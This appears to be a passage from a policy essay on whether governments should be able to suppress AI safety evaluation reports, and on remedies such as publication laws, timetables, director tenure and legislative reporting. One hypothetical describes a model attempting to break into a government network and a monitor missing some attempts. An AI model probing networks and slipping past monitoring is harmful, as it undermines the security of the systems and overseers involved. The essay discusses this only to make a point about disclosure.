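When AISI dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, it also stopped listing "public accountability" on its website as a reason for evaluating models, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Its stated aim became keeping the public "safe and secure", which doesn't require it to publish its findings.

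### The case for letting governments decide

Governments have some good reasons to control publication. Besides helping attackers, a report can reveal what the state can detect. Suppose a model tries ten ways of entering a government network and the monitoring system catches seven. The three it misses are the most useful part of the report, both to the officials repairing the network and to a foreign spy. The government might reasonably wait for the repairs before publishing even how many attempts succeeded.

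Ministers also have to answer for what officials say. If AISI announced that a popular chatbot could help terrorists, MPs would ask the government the same day what it was going to do, and a minister who had only just read the report couldn't give a sensible answer. This is a good argument for telling the minister a few days early, but a much weaker one for a veto, because the reports a minister most wants to block may be the ones that show the government has done too little.

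Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Trump's science adviser supporting a role for the NSA in testing AI models, but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe software.

### How classification differs from scientific review

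Officials who classify a finding and scientists who review it for information hazards are both trying to prevent harm, but they work very differently:

| | Classification | Information-hazard review |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An official with the authority to classify | Researchers, ideally with an outside expert |
| Main question | Would disclosure damage national security? | Would publication do more harm than good? |
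| Usual outcome | Only people with a clearance can read it | Redaction, limited sharing or a delay |
| Penalty for ignoring the decision | Possibly prison | Possibly a job or future access |

Reviewers can reach opposite decisions about the same report, depending on whether they consider the benefits of publication as well as the harm. Suppose publishing a weakness would help attackers do £2 million of damage but would let companies prevent £10 million of damage. A scientific committee would probably publish the report, but an official who considers only the harm would not.

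In the United States, a document that reveals classified information generally has to be classified too. If the NSA's tests are secret, a report on how a model scored in them may also be secret, even if the model did badly and poses no danger. The centre could avoid this by using public tests, such as the browser test in the Kimi K3 report, which Carnegie Mellon University developed.

Some American classification rules help the public. Under the order that President Obama signed in 2009, an official who classifies information must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and must set a date or event for declassification. Officials may not classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. These rules are hard to enforce, since outsiders can't read what has been classified. They also don't seem to have applied to the halt of June 2026. According to press reports,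 the centre was told to stop publishing, and there was no decision that each assessment was secret. A properly classified report would at least have had a named level of secrecy and a date for review.

### Making silence harder

The most direct remedy is a law that requires publication. America's National Transportation Safety Board must report on the accidents it investigates and publish its reports, even if the airline or manufacturer objects. A similar law for AI testing would have made the June halt much harder. Cairncross could not have overridden the law with an instruction, so the government would have had to classify particular results or persuade Congress to change the law. The law would have protected the NIST study only if it covered research by invited outsiders as well as the centre's own tests.

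The effect of a law requiring institutes to publish their findings would depend on its wording. Trump's plan told the centre to publish "as appropriate", and British ministers promise AISI's results "where possible". Such phrases let anyone who wants to withhold a report say that publishing it would be inappropriate or impossible. A stronger rule would set a deadline and allow exceptions only for specific harms.

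In late June 2026 a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, the main bill on the centre's future. It would write the centre into law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST, but Transformer's account of the bill mentions no duty to publish. According to Transformer, the bill would in effect let the centre continue its current work, which by then no longer included publishing model assessments. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license and oversee private auditors of AI companies. That could give the centre more power without making its findings public.

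AISI has no founding law either. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he planned to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory. That would have helped AISI get access to models, but not necessarily publish what it learned about them.

A fixed timetable is a milder remedy. Britain's official statisticians announce release dates in advance, and the rules let ministers see most figures no more than 24 hours early. If a minister delayed bad unemployment figures, people would notice on the morning they were due. When DSIT announced AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it promised that the report would become "a regular publication" but gave no date for the next one. If NIST had promised to publish its red-teaming report within 90 days of finishing it, reporters could have asked about it in spring 2025, rather than first learning of it that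 August.

An institute could also publish a reason for each report it withholds. Since a 1973 court decision, American agencies sued for records have usually had to list the documents they are withholding and explain which legal exemption covers each one. This would have been most useful for the NIST study, because no official would want to write that it was withheld to avoid annoying the next president. It would also have answered Khanna, who had to ask for the specific justification for removing the agreements and blocking the reports. Officials might write "national security" every time, but the public would still know how many reports existed.

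### Protecting the director

The American centre's leaders have had little job security. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then ran the centre as well.

Other bodies that publish unwelcome findings have stronger protection. The head of the US Government Accountability Office serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. In Britain, removing the head of the National Audit Office takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament. These officials are easier to protect because they work for the legislature. In 2020 the US Supreme Court struck down a law protecting the sole director of a consumer finance regulator from dismissal by the president, so Congress might not be able to protect the head of a centre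 inside the Department of Commerce.

Job security would have helped Burns, but it might not have prevented the halt. Fall was in charge in June, and the centre complied. Job security helps only if the director is willing to refuse an instruction, and it doesn't protect the institute's budget or other staff. A publication timetable may be more effective. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. The bureau still published the next month's figures, which were also weak, on schedule.

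### Telling the legislature

If a finding is too dangerous for the public, the government can still show it to elected representatives. The five senators suggested a sensible format when they asked for an unclassified reply about the restrictions on AI models, with a classified annex if necessary. Similarly, members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee see secret material and publish reports with asterisks that show readers where material was removed.

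The executive order did not require the agencies to report to Congress about their classified tests. Congress would have learned of the June halt directly from regular reports. Instead, Budd learned of it from the press and wrote his letter 17 days after the Wall Street Journal's story.

Ministers largely decide whether AISI reports to Parliament. In a letter about the institute's new name, Kyle promised to keep both Houses updated on its work, but didn't say how often. Committees can make such correspondence more useful by publishing it, which lets everyone see when a minister's answer is vague. When the chair of the science committee wrote to the government about its research agency ARIA in 2026, she said she would publish both her letter and the reply, according to UK Parliament.

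Reporting to the legislature depends on the government's cooperation. The office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, twice temporarily stopped sending reports to Congress, according to 1news.az's *U.S. intelligence agencies have reduced the sharing of intelligence with Congress*, a summary of Reuters reporting. The pauses followed the American strikes on Iran in 2025 and the capture of Venezuela's president in 2026. Reuters' sources also said that some analysts avoided conclusions that differed from the White House's position. If AI testers did the same, their reports to legislators could be dishonest even if they all arrived on time.

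### Letting someone else publish

A government that pays outsiders to do research makes that research harder to suppress. In 1985 President Reagan adopted a policy that federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification when security required secrecy. Under such terms, an official who dislikes a university's paper can't simply tell the researchers to delay publication.

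The NIST study had co-authors from outside government, at least one of whom was willing to say publicly that the report existed. If NIST had funded the exercise through a grant that guaranteed the right to publish, these co-authors could have released their findings without NIST's approval. They would still have had to consider whether the details might help attackers. Relying on grants also has limits, because a government could retaliate by refusing the next one and academics rarely get access to unreleased models.

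A government has less power to stop a foreign partner from publishing. AISI also posted the Kimi K3 assessment on its own website, so the White House couldn't have removed every official copy. It isn't known whether the joint work helped the American centre get permission to publish or the White House would have allowed a report on a Chinese model anyway.

The partner needs its own evidence, though, because AISI would damage its relationship with the American centre if it published test results given to it in confidence. AISI would do better to run its own tests, but Washington could interfere with those too, as the White House showed in September 2026 when it asked companies to withhold new models from AISI. Open-weight models are the exception, because either institute can test them and discover what the other has suppressed.
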